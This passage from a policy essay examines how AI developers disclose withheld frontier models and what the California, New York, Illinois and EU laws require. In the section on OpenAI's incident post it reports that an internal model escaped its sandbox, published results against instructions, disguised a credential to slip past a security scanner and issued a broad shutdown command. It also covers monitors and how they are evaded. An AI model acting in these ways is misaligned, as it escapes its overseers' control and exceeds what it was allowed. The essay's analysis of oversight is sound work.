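ilSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that a researcher at the University of Waterloo separately compiled all 175,187 modules. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved in late November. That says little about whether the proof is sound, because the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. Understanding it may also take a long time. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that he accepted the result but did not yet understand it.

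Far less is public about the model. Alpöge's note did not identify the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic took no part in the announcement and did not respond to the Associated Press. Four days later, Mills reported that Alpöge had used an unreleased "research" version. That could be Model 2, which Anthropic had disclosed in its August Risk Report, or a newer model. The work took six weeks, so if he used one version throughout, Anthropic had it by early October.

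Alpöge found the proof late on Sunday 15 November and messaged Amodei to ask whether he could announce it. Anthropic was about to list its shares, and Alpöge published the day after the listing. The five-day delay therefore seems to have been due more to the listing than to safety concerns.

### What nobody can check from a proof

The Lean community could verify Alpöge's proof without access to Claude. This makes mathematics unusually good evidence that a model, or a model and a person together, can do something difficult. But a reader cannot tell from the finished code how much computing power Claude used, how many approaches failed or how much the mathematician contributed.

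Suppose two companies each publish a correct proof of the same theorem. At the first, an employee typed in the problem and the model returned the proof that evening. At the second, a leading expert chose the method, ran the model a thousand times and kept one attempt. The first company has a model that could give any customer the abilities of a leading mathematician, while the second has a useful assistant for people who are already experts.

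It is hard to say which company's case the Riemann proof resembles. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work towards a promising approach but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that Anthropic had said in August that it was working on the problem with Claude and did not expect its methods to lead to a proof. Between August and November, Anthropic may have got a much better model, or Alpöge may have had a much better idea.

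The Navier–Stokes result led to an open dispute about human contributions. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem, partly with AI tools, and Buckmaster said that OpenAI had followed their route. Some critics accused the company of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its products. OpenAI strongly denies wrongdoing. Checking the proof cannot settle the dispute, because its correctness does not depend on where the ideas came from.

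The day after that announcement, Peter Woit of Columbia University suggested a remedy in *A Modest Proposal*. Experimental scientists have to describe how they obtained a result, and he thinks mathematicians who use AI agents should do the same by publishing the agents, training data, prompts and dates. He mainly wants others to be able to adopt the methods and settle who deserves credit. The same record would also help people with no interest in mathematics judge how capable an unreleased model is by itself. A developer might reasonably keep the training data private, but prompts and counts of failed runs would reveal much less to competitors.

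The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the October release altogether and called it a demonstration of power, according to The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this*. Its objection is partly about access. If only a developer's staff can use the strongest model, other mathematicians can read its answers but cannot ask it their own questions.

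### An incident disclosed after the fix

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the misconduct of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős conjecture. During limited, monitored use inside the company, OpenAI saw behaviour that its tests had not caught.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to share its results only on an internal channel. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then posted the results on a public site, following the instructions for the benchmark it was working on. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already copied the method. One was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. It credited the post in its own entry. In another case, OpenAI's model disguised a credential to get it past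 a security scanner while trying to recover other systems' private answers.

OpenAI paused access to the model and used the incidents to write new tests. It also built a monitor that follows a whole task rather than judging each action separately, and that can stop the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity, including a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. Some readers would consider that more than a minor fault, and they can dispute the rating because OpenAI published the example.

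When OpenAI published the post, staff had been using the model again for several weeks. OpenAI gave no dates for the incidents, the pause or the restart, so outsiders cannot tell how long it waited to disclose them. It had a good reason not to publicise a security weakness before fixing it, but that reason no longer applied once the model was back in use. Waiting allowed the company to report that it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards, but it also meant that nobody outside could question those safeguards before the restart.

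OpenAI probably could have said nothing about this model's misconduct, since most of it took place on the company's own systems, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face that month had an outside victim. To its credit, the post also includes details that make the company look careless. But it omits the number of incidents and the number of employees with access, and readers cannot tell whether the examples were typical or the worst.

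### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their products, and that these had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

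The sources also described a debate about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. A milder option would give outsiders limited access through products for business, science or mathematics. Either plan would make it harder for criminals to misuse a model but would not remove the danger from a model that is hard to control. Business Today reports that researchers also see risks in internal testing and use.

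Delaney and Acharya suggested in 2025 that society could use the months between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its public release as an "adaptation buffer", for example by letting security firms patch software. This works only if somebody outside the company knows about the capability. If developers kept a model internal permanently, they would need an occasion other than a release to tell outsiders about it.

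OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that releases might take longer under safety rules the company had recently introduced. Anthropic's spokesperson said its responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves". The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. In the remarks Axios quotes, neither company confirmed or denied having a model that its staff considered unsafe to release.

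Mills had two dozen sources, a lot for a news report, so the account is unlikely to rest on one or two people with a grievance. It also fits what OpenAI had already disclosed, including the deception that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. But readers cannot tell how many of the sources had used the models rather than only heard about them. Ten people who call a model uncontrollable may all be describing the same incident. Readers also cannot tell what proportion of staff "many employees" represents, and people who are alarmed are more likely to call a reporter than others are.

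The sources understandably stayed anonymous, since they could lose their jobs and whistleblowers have limited legal protection. According to International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that the public deserved to hear from them directly. If they testified by name, legislators could at least ask which models they meant and what they had seen.

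### The gaps in each account

The five items that a developer can disclose about a withheld model show how differently these accounts inform the public:

| Item | Published results | OpenAI's incident post | Axios report |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the model exists | Yes, usually without a name | Yes, without a name | Yes, but as an unspecified group |
| What it can do | Mathematics only | Long independent tasks, and ways round restrictions | "Far more powerful" than products, no scores |
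| Why the developer is holding it back | Not stated | Reasons for pausing internal use, not for withholding the model | Staff doubt that anyone can control it |
| Who has access | Not stated, apart from Alpöge | A limited number of staff | Not stated |
| What would change the decision | Not stated | New safeguards, for internal use only | No agreed condition |

Developers choose which results to publish, and a solved problem is good publicity, so results tend to show a model at its best. The Axios sources spoke because they were worried, and gave almost no detail on what the models do well. OpenAI's July post came closest to covering both strengths and faults, because it traced the model's success at hard, open-ended problems and its misconduct to the same persistence. The model kept looking for ways past a barrier where earlier models had given up.

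The Erdős result in May showed that that model was remarkably good at mathematics but gave no reason to think it might break out of a test. OpenAI published an account of its behavior two months later. The company has published far more mathematics from the model behind the 722 manuscripts, but its October post contains no comparable account of how that model behaves.

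## What the law requires developers to report about unreleased models

California, the European Union, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring AI developers to report some of what they used to disclose voluntarily. The California and EU rules already apply. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though some duties in Illinois start a year later. All four require the fullest report when a developer first releases a model to outsiders. Before that release, developers mostly report to officials in confidence, and in the EU they may not have to report a model at all if they only use it internally.

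### What counts as deployment in California

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53*, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Many of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. The definition does not mention the general public, so one outside customer is enough. Giving Claude Mythos Preview to partners to secure their own software fits this definition, which avoids the dispute over what "public deployment" meant in Anthropic's own policy.

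Many of those partners had the model for weeks before Anthropic published its system card. Under the exception for evaluation, the report was not yet due if they were mainly testing the model during that time. If they were mainly using it to secure their own code, and the model was above the computing threshold, the report was due when the first partner got access. SB 53 has no rule for deciding which purpose is the main one when a partner does both.

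A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new model. The report gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their safety framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

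The public therefore learns that the model exists and something about its dangers. But the developer does not have to explain why it is limiting access, name the organisations that have it or state what would change the decision.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

Large developers have two further duties that apply before deployment. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they protect unreleased weights and how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally". They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

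A framework describes procedures and need not mention any particular model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework, but the law does require developers to follow what they have written. If a company copied Anthropic's voluntary 30-day rule on unreleased models into its framework, breaking the rule could cost it up to $1 million.

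The public cannot see the quarterly summaries. Developers file them through Cal OES's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA) portal, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review reports of serious incidents but not the summaries. The office's annual public report, which starts in January 2027, will cover only incidents.

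The summaries are also limited to catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
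- evade the control of its developer or user.

Hacking is therefore covered, although Anthropic's policy sets no separate threshold for it. But the wording fits a model that attacks on its own better than one that helps a criminal who directs each step.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days and indicate whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow for an unreleased model. Theft of the model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An internal OpenAI model disguised a credential to get past a security scanner, which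 may have met the first condition, but whether it met the second is debatable.

### Redactions and misleading statements

Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader might therefore learn that a company removed test results for security reasons but not whether the results were good or bad.

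SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

This prohibition covers unreleased models too. If a company's tests show that an internal model can attack power grids by itself, and its chief executive tells reporters that none of its models poses such a danger, the company may have broken the law. If the chief executive had declined to comment, the ban would probably not apply, because it concerns statements. The rule therefore discourages false reassurance but does little about quiet delay. It may also encourage companies to say less, since a company that publishes nothing about an internal model has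 no statement to defend.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the transparency rules.

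If such an employee sues for retaliation, they first have to show that the report probably contributed to how the company treated them. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway. The court may also order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report.

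These rules would not have protected employees just for speaking to Axios about unreleased models, as some did. The rules could protect staff who told the attorney general the same thing, but only those with the right responsibilities and only if the concern was serious enough. An engineer who uses a dangerous model every day may not qualify, though an older California law still covers other employees who report violations. A company's silence about a model counts as a violation to report only if the law required the company to speak.

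Illinois has almost the same protections. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the anonymous channel and monthly updates as improvements on California's approach, but SB 53 already requires both. The firm also notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

### When the EU rules begin to apply

The EU's AI Act requires reporting earlier than any of the state laws. A provider must notify the European Commission of a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, which the Act links to a threshold of computing power. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the deadline as two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". If a company realises on 1 January that a training run will cross the threshold, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 January, even if training continues until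 the summer.

However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy shows. A developer could argue that a model still in training is therefore not yet covered. But if models in training were never covered, the Act would have little reason to require notification when a provider merely knows that a model will meet the condition. The more natural reading is that the early deadline applies to a model intended for the EU market. This leaves it unclear whether the deadline applies to a model that the developer never means to sell there.

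The Commission's guidance only partly resolves this. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the duties start when a provider first makes a model available on the Union market. The Commission had indicated that it would clarify the duties that apply during development, but Orrick found no significant explanation in the Commission's guidelines. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to models used for internal processes if those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights in the Union.

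A model used to decide which Europeans may open an account would presumably qualify, even if nobody outside the company could use it, but one used only to run laboratory experiments might not. Anthropic's Model 2 is harder to classify because it writes software and generates training data that may help build products sold in Europe. The Commission, and eventually the courts, would have to decide whether that work is "essential" to those products.

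### What goes into the EU's Model Report

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance by other means. Signatories must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, before placing a model on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report describes the model's characteristics, the assessment of systemic risks and the measures taken against them.

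Delaney and colleagues identify two parts of the report that bear on internal use. One describes how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The other describes all the developer's security measures. An official who reads the report could therefore learn that a model had been used to train its successors for months before it launched. California does not require developers to reveal this in their public reports.

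Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), an official would learn about a model only when its launch was near. Signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But CSET describes the full risk process as one that companies must carry out around major deployment decisions, such as a release in the EU or a significant update. If a company never plans a release, its Model Report may never come due. Delaney and colleagues call the EU's coverage of internal use "less clear-cut" than that of the American laws.

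### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026) copies most of the rules on deployment, frontier frameworks and internal use in California's SB 53, but gives officials more control. A developer that wants to file its internal-use summaries less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office may share the summaries with other government bodies, whereas SB 53 expressly permits such sharing only for incident reports and employees' reports.

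The office can also write rules requiring developers to report or publish more. These rules could require them to announce significant internal models, although the RAISE Act does not direct the office to do this. Companies must file a statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, but the statement covers their owners, offices and contacts, not their models.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, adds independent audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company each year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and checks whether the company has followed the rules on its framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

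Akerman, another law firm, observes that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework. The Illinois audit partly fills this gap. For example, the public could learn from it that a company had failed to send the state its summaries, though the summaries would stay confidential. But the auditor checks whether the company followed the rules, not whether it should have announced a model.

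Illinois also has a slightly wider exception to its definition of deployment, covering access given mainly for research on the model itself. Letting a university study how a withheld model behaves would not trigger a public report, but letting a security company use the model to study its customers' software probably would.

### One model under four laws

Suppose a large developer based in California also operates in New York and Illinois. On 1 March 2028, its staff start using a new frontier model. On 12 April, it gives the model to 50 partners, who use it to secure their own software. It never sells the model to anyone else. The company last sent each state an internal-use summary on 15 February and follows the standard three-month schedule.

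| Law | What the public must get | What officials must get in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Transparency report by 12 April | Summary of internal-use risk assessments, to the Office of Emergency Services by 15 May |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Transparency report by 12 April | The same kind of summary, to the new office in the Department of Financial Services by 15 May |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Transparency report by 12 April, and a redacted audit within 30 days of the company receiving it | The same kind of summary, to the state's emergency management agency by 15 May |
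| EU AI Act and Code | Not the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office | Notification within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the condition, and a Model Report before 12 April, if the rules apply |

One transparency report can satisfy all three states if its risk summaries are also in the machine-readable format Illinois requires. In the EU, whether the company has placed the model on the Union market depends largely on where its partners are. It probably has if one of them is a German bank, even if the bank pays nothing, and probably has not if all 50 are American and use the model only in the United States.

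The state summaries arrive 75 days after staff start using the model and 33 days after the partners get it. Officials in all three states could therefore first learn about the model from the company's website. During the six weeks of internal use, the state laws don't require the company to tell anyone about this model unless a summary falls due or a serious incident occurs.

If the company cancels the partner programme and keeps the model to itself, it does not have to publish a transparency report. The states would still receive summaries, but only of assessments the company had carried out, and the EU might receive nothing. None of the three laws defines internal use or lists what a summary must contain. Anthropic was in a similar position with Model 2 under California's SB 53. It had to report to the state any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law did not specifically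 require it to tell the public that the model existed.

### Telling officials and telling the public

If a model stays inside the company, the American laws require its developer to report confidentially to officials but not to disclose anything publicly. Once outsiders can use the model, the state laws require some confidential reporting and some public disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU relies more on its regulator.

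There are good reasons to keep some reports confidential. California's legislators found that releasing information about internal risks could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A company can tell an official, for example, that its monitoring misses one attack in five, but it could hardly publish that before fixing the weakness. Delaney and colleagues warn that publicly describing safeguards against disloyal employees could help those employees evade them.

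But confidential reporting helps only if officials can act on what they read. SB 53 does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to stop a company from using or releasing a model, and the confidential summaries do not warn the public. Security concerns apply mainly to details, so they do not explain why the public should not know that a much stronger model exists. Proposals that go beyond the current law try to answer whether the public should be told.

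### Enforcement so far

These laws are too new to have a long enforcement record. The duties in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A 2026 implementing regulation sets out the procedure the Commission must follow, which includes letting a provider respond to preliminary findings before fining it.

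JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written in early 2026, explains that a US federal executive order had increased scrutiny of state AI laws but did not override them. Overriding them would require further action by federal agencies or the courts.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. New York and Illinois will allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a transparency report and complain if it hasn't, but they would not notice if it failed to file an internal-use summary in California, because they cannot see which summaries the state has received.

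## What a disclosure should contain, and what it can leave out

The American state laws leave open what a developer's summary of internal risks must contain, and two research papers from April 2026 suggest answers. Charnock and colleagues list the facts a developer should reveal about the models it uses internally. Delaney and colleagues explain how a developer should argue that such a model is safe, and when it should make the argument again. Neither paper is mainly about withheld models, but most of their advice applies to any withheld model that the developer's staff are using.

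### Fifteen questions for developers

Charnock and colleagues put 15 questions to developers, in four categories. For each category they weigh what outsiders would gain against what the company or the public might lose.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; internal models' share of the computing power used to run models in-house | Outsiders can follow progress inside the company | Rivals learn its strategy and may speed up |
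| Usage | Tasks; how long a model works without human steering | Outsiders can judge how much damage an accident might do | Rivals learn how the company works, and weak oversight attracts criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; results of attempts to defeat it | Experts can point out weaknesses | Attackers can exploit them |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access | Outsiders can see which dangers the company has considered | Companies may avoid examining themselves too closely |

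Advocates of disclosure usually suggest publishing a summary and giving the sensitive details to a regulator or an independent evaluator. For example, a company could announce that a model generates training data but tell only an evaluator which training runs use it. They also argue that describing how a company trains a model to behave well rarely exposes a weakness, while describing the filters and monitors that catch bad behaviour may show an attacker how to evade them.

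David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence for giving experts access but weaker evidence for publication, because Rein found the vulnerabilities by testing the system, not by reading a public description of it.

If a company cannot answer all 15 questions, Charnock and colleagues would start with four:

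- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

A developer that publishes the percentage of changes reviewed by experts should also publish the total number of changes, because the number left unreviewed can rise while the percentage stays the same. If experts review 95 per cent of 2,000 changes a week, 100 go in unreviewed. If AI then raises the total to 20,000 a week, the same percentage leaves 1,000 unreviewed.

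Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer this to adding a section to each system card, which might miss work unrelated to the model being released. The choice matters more for a withheld model, which may have no launch to prompt a system card.

### Arguing that internal use is safe

Delaney and colleagues ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using a model internally is acceptably safe. It has to cover both the threat of a model that misbehaves on its own and the threat of an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. For each threat, the developer discusses means, motive and opportunity.

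| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving model | Scores on research and hacking tests; ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it seems unobserved; past misconduct | Permissions; share of staged sabotage that monitors catch |
| Disloyal insider | How much more the internal model helps with weapons than public models do | Background checks; past security violations | Number of people with access to the weights; logging |

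The three kinds of argument will not last equally well. A developer might argue this year that its model is too weak to hide sabotage in code, but a better model could undermine that argument next year. Arguments about opportunity depend on controls, which can fail unless the company keeps testing them with its own attacks. Delaney and colleagues therefore expect arguments about motive to become the most important, although motive is difficult to measure because models sometimes act as if they share their developer's aims when they do not.

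A model is in scope if it poses a higher risk than any model the developer has released. It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If the model invalidates the previous safety case, the developer has 14 days to send the regulator a new one. If it undermines only part of the case, a shorter update is enough. Quarterly reports cover small changes that add up.

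If this rule had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's decision to give its staff wide access on 24 February had started the reporting period, the regulator would have had a report by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. The public would have been entitled only to a redacted summary.

Delaney and colleagues also want developers to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. When deciding what to redact, developers should consider whether a misbehaving model might read the published text.

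But their standard for acceptable risk becomes easier to meet if public models become more dangerous, because the developer need only show that internal use poses no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools. Charnock and colleagues worry about a similar excuse, in which a company defends its own governance by pointing to a competitor whose governance is worse. Publishing the underlying test scores would help readers see any rise in the absolute level of risk.

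### Announcing policies or announcing capabilities

In January 2025, METR recommended that companies publish their policies, but not necessarily everything about their models. The policies would cover how a company decides to train larger models, when it discloses dangerous capabilities, and how it limits the risks of development and internal use. METR also wanted much stronger protection for whistleblowers, to give the public some assurance that companies were following their policies.

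A policy reveals almost nothing about any particular model, and outsiders can criticise it before a dangerous model exists. But they may not know when a model has triggered it. Anthropic had published its rule on reporting internal models before it announced Mythos Preview, and readers still could not tell whether the company had complied.

*We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, calls for companies to disclose breakthrough capabilities as soon as they discover them. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the research institute that published Delaney and colleagues' paper, argues in the article that disclosure should come "closer in time to when the capabilities are noticed" so the public has more time to prepare. The article also calls for forecasts of risks over the coming months and years.

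It is often unclear when a company has discovered a capability. A researcher may see a surprising result on Monday, colleagues may reproduce it by Friday, and the company may finish its formal tests a month later. Announcing Monday's result risks a false alarm, but waiting for the formal tests uses up much of the time Wildeford wants to give the public.

A policy of the kind METR recommends could define in advance when a capability counts as "discovered". For example, a company could promise to make an announcement within 14 days of any model succeeding in half its attempts at a named hacking test. The company would then have little room to redefine the term once it had a commercial reason to wait.

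### What people could do with the information

An early warning is useful if somebody can act on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists ways different groups could respond. Governments could test how serious the capability is and secure vulnerable systems. AI companies could develop countermeasures, and firms that rent out computing power could tighten their security and keep records that help verify whether customers follow the rules.

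A confidential warning could lead to all of this. But public disclosure also helps people whom no official thinks to warn, and it helps when the public's own judgement is the best defence. METR gives the example of image generators without safeguards, which can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who know this can be suitably suspicious of a shocking photograph that they might otherwise believe.

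Disclosure also lets outsiders challenge a developer's decisions. In the AI Futures Project post *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He predicts that if a company trains AGI in secret, only a few dozen people will be responsible for working out whether it is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide which concerns to take seriously.

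He wants companies to publish their safety cases and let employees criticise them in public without prior approval. He also wants at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored access to every model still in internal use. He thinks these measures together would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. The range is clearly a guess, and much of the benefit would come from access, but researchers need to know a model exists before they can ask for access to it.

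Kokotajlo also worries that a few people who control a secret AGI could use it to take over a government or, more modestly, to avoid being held responsible for earlier recklessness. He argues that this is less likely if the rest of society knows what is happening.

A commenter on a forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubts that disclosure would spread power. The commenter argues that the US president would take control if developers told the president, and that even if they told the public, there would be no reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity into instructions for the AI. Kokotajlo partly concedes the point, since he expects the same small group to keep making the decisions, but with more people in the discussion.

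The objection shows that disclosure is not enough to distribute power, but courts and legislators can't limit a power they don't know about. The case for disclosure does not depend on AGI. A company whose internal model can find flaws in everyone else's software already has an advantage over other firms, and those firms have reason to want to know about it.

### What rivals would learn

Developers often worry that an announcement will speed up their competitors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how companies feel pressure to answer a rival's breakthrough with their own releases, often cutting short planned safety tests. An announcement also shows that a goal is achievable, which can attract investors to anyone else pursuing it. The forecasters OpenAI consulted about GPT-4 expected a quieter launch to slow the race.

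Kokotajlo used to agree, but he now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from a US Congress that might have cut its funding, but not from the Soviet Union.

The comparison works less well for competing American companies, which probably spy on each other less effectively than Soviet agents spied on the bomb programme. A rival could learn from detailed internal test scores which line of research is working. It could learn even more from access to the withheld model, because it could train its own model on the answers. These are fair objections to Kokotajlo's proposals, which include a public table of a company's best internal scores and access for researchers. They are much weaker objections to a short statement that a model exists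 and is dangerous in a particular way.

People in the industry and their investors may also know roughly what the leading companies have. If so, secrecy mainly affects the public, who have no credible source and can dismiss the rumours as hype. Amodei recalls that a couple of other companies could already see the power of such models in 2022, which fits this view.

The public might lose something from disclosure if the developer would use a six-month secret lead to run more safety tests, but might lose very little if the developer would use that time to build the next model faster. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening while the model is secret.

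Companies that guard their secrets well would also lose the most from compulsory disclosure, and they may be more careful in other ways too. But secrecy does not necessarily slow anyone down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to encourage secrecy and make public debate harder.

The risk of helping rivals is a strong reason to keep training methods private, but usually a weak reason to hide a model's existence. The exception is when a model has an ability that competitors don't suspect is within reach, because the announcement itself could redirect their work.

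### Thieves and attackers

An announcement may also attract thieves. Acharya and Delaney write in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that internal models are a prime target, including for nation-states, and that the industry's security is probably insufficient against such attackers.

Foreign intelligence services are the most capable thieves and also the most likely to know about a withheld model already, so announcing it would mostly alert less capable thieves. Delaney and colleagues add that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than the weights of a public one. A developer can reduce the risk of theft by improving security before the announcement, but it needs a deadline. Otherwise, it could cite unfinished security work to justify never disclosing the model.

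A description of a dangerous capability can also tell attackers where to look. Biologists have dealt with this problem longer than AI developers have. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends anticipating the hazard before doing the work, considering how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

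Suppose a withheld model can find flaws in the pumps that hospitals use to deliver drugs. Attackers would learn from a public warning that the pumps are vulnerable, but they would still have to find a flaw. The warning helps hospitals more than attackers if hospitals can disconnect the pumps from their networks the same day. But if the pumps stop working when disconnected, hospitals can do little until the manufacturer has a fix, so the manufacturer should hear first.

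Two recent mathematical models address the related question of who should get access to a dangerous AI model first. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), defenders have to build and test a patch, while attackers only have to turn a flaw into a weapon. Giving both sides the same AI therefore speeds attackers up more, while giving it to defenders early provides a protective head start. Early access for defenders was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of the calculations, though these used estimates produced with the help of language models.

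In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a comparable one. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding can give attackers an advantage. His results depended strongly on the ranges he assumed, so they cannot show how long a head start should last.

Commey's reasoning also applies to announcements, although neither model is about them. Keeping quiet about a danger protects people only from attackers who would not otherwise learn of it. It also leaves defenders unprepared if they would not hear of the danger another way.

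### Claims that nobody can check

A developer may announce a dangerous model because the warning makes its technology look impressive. Wildeford complains that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may not be able to verify a report, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because regulators could later compare the written record with the facts.

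This seems optimistic for a withheld model. A written record exposes a false claim only if somebody later learns the truth, and a model that never goes on sale may never face an independent test. Meanwhile, a company can gain customers and investors from an exaggerated claim.

Still, the objection is to unchecked disclosure, and companies would not solve that problem by staying silent, because outsiders cannot check whether a silent company has anything to hide. Giving an evaluator access, as four companies did for METR's report in May 2026, would help more. A fixed list of questions would also make it harder for companies to leave out faults.

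### Between full publication and silence

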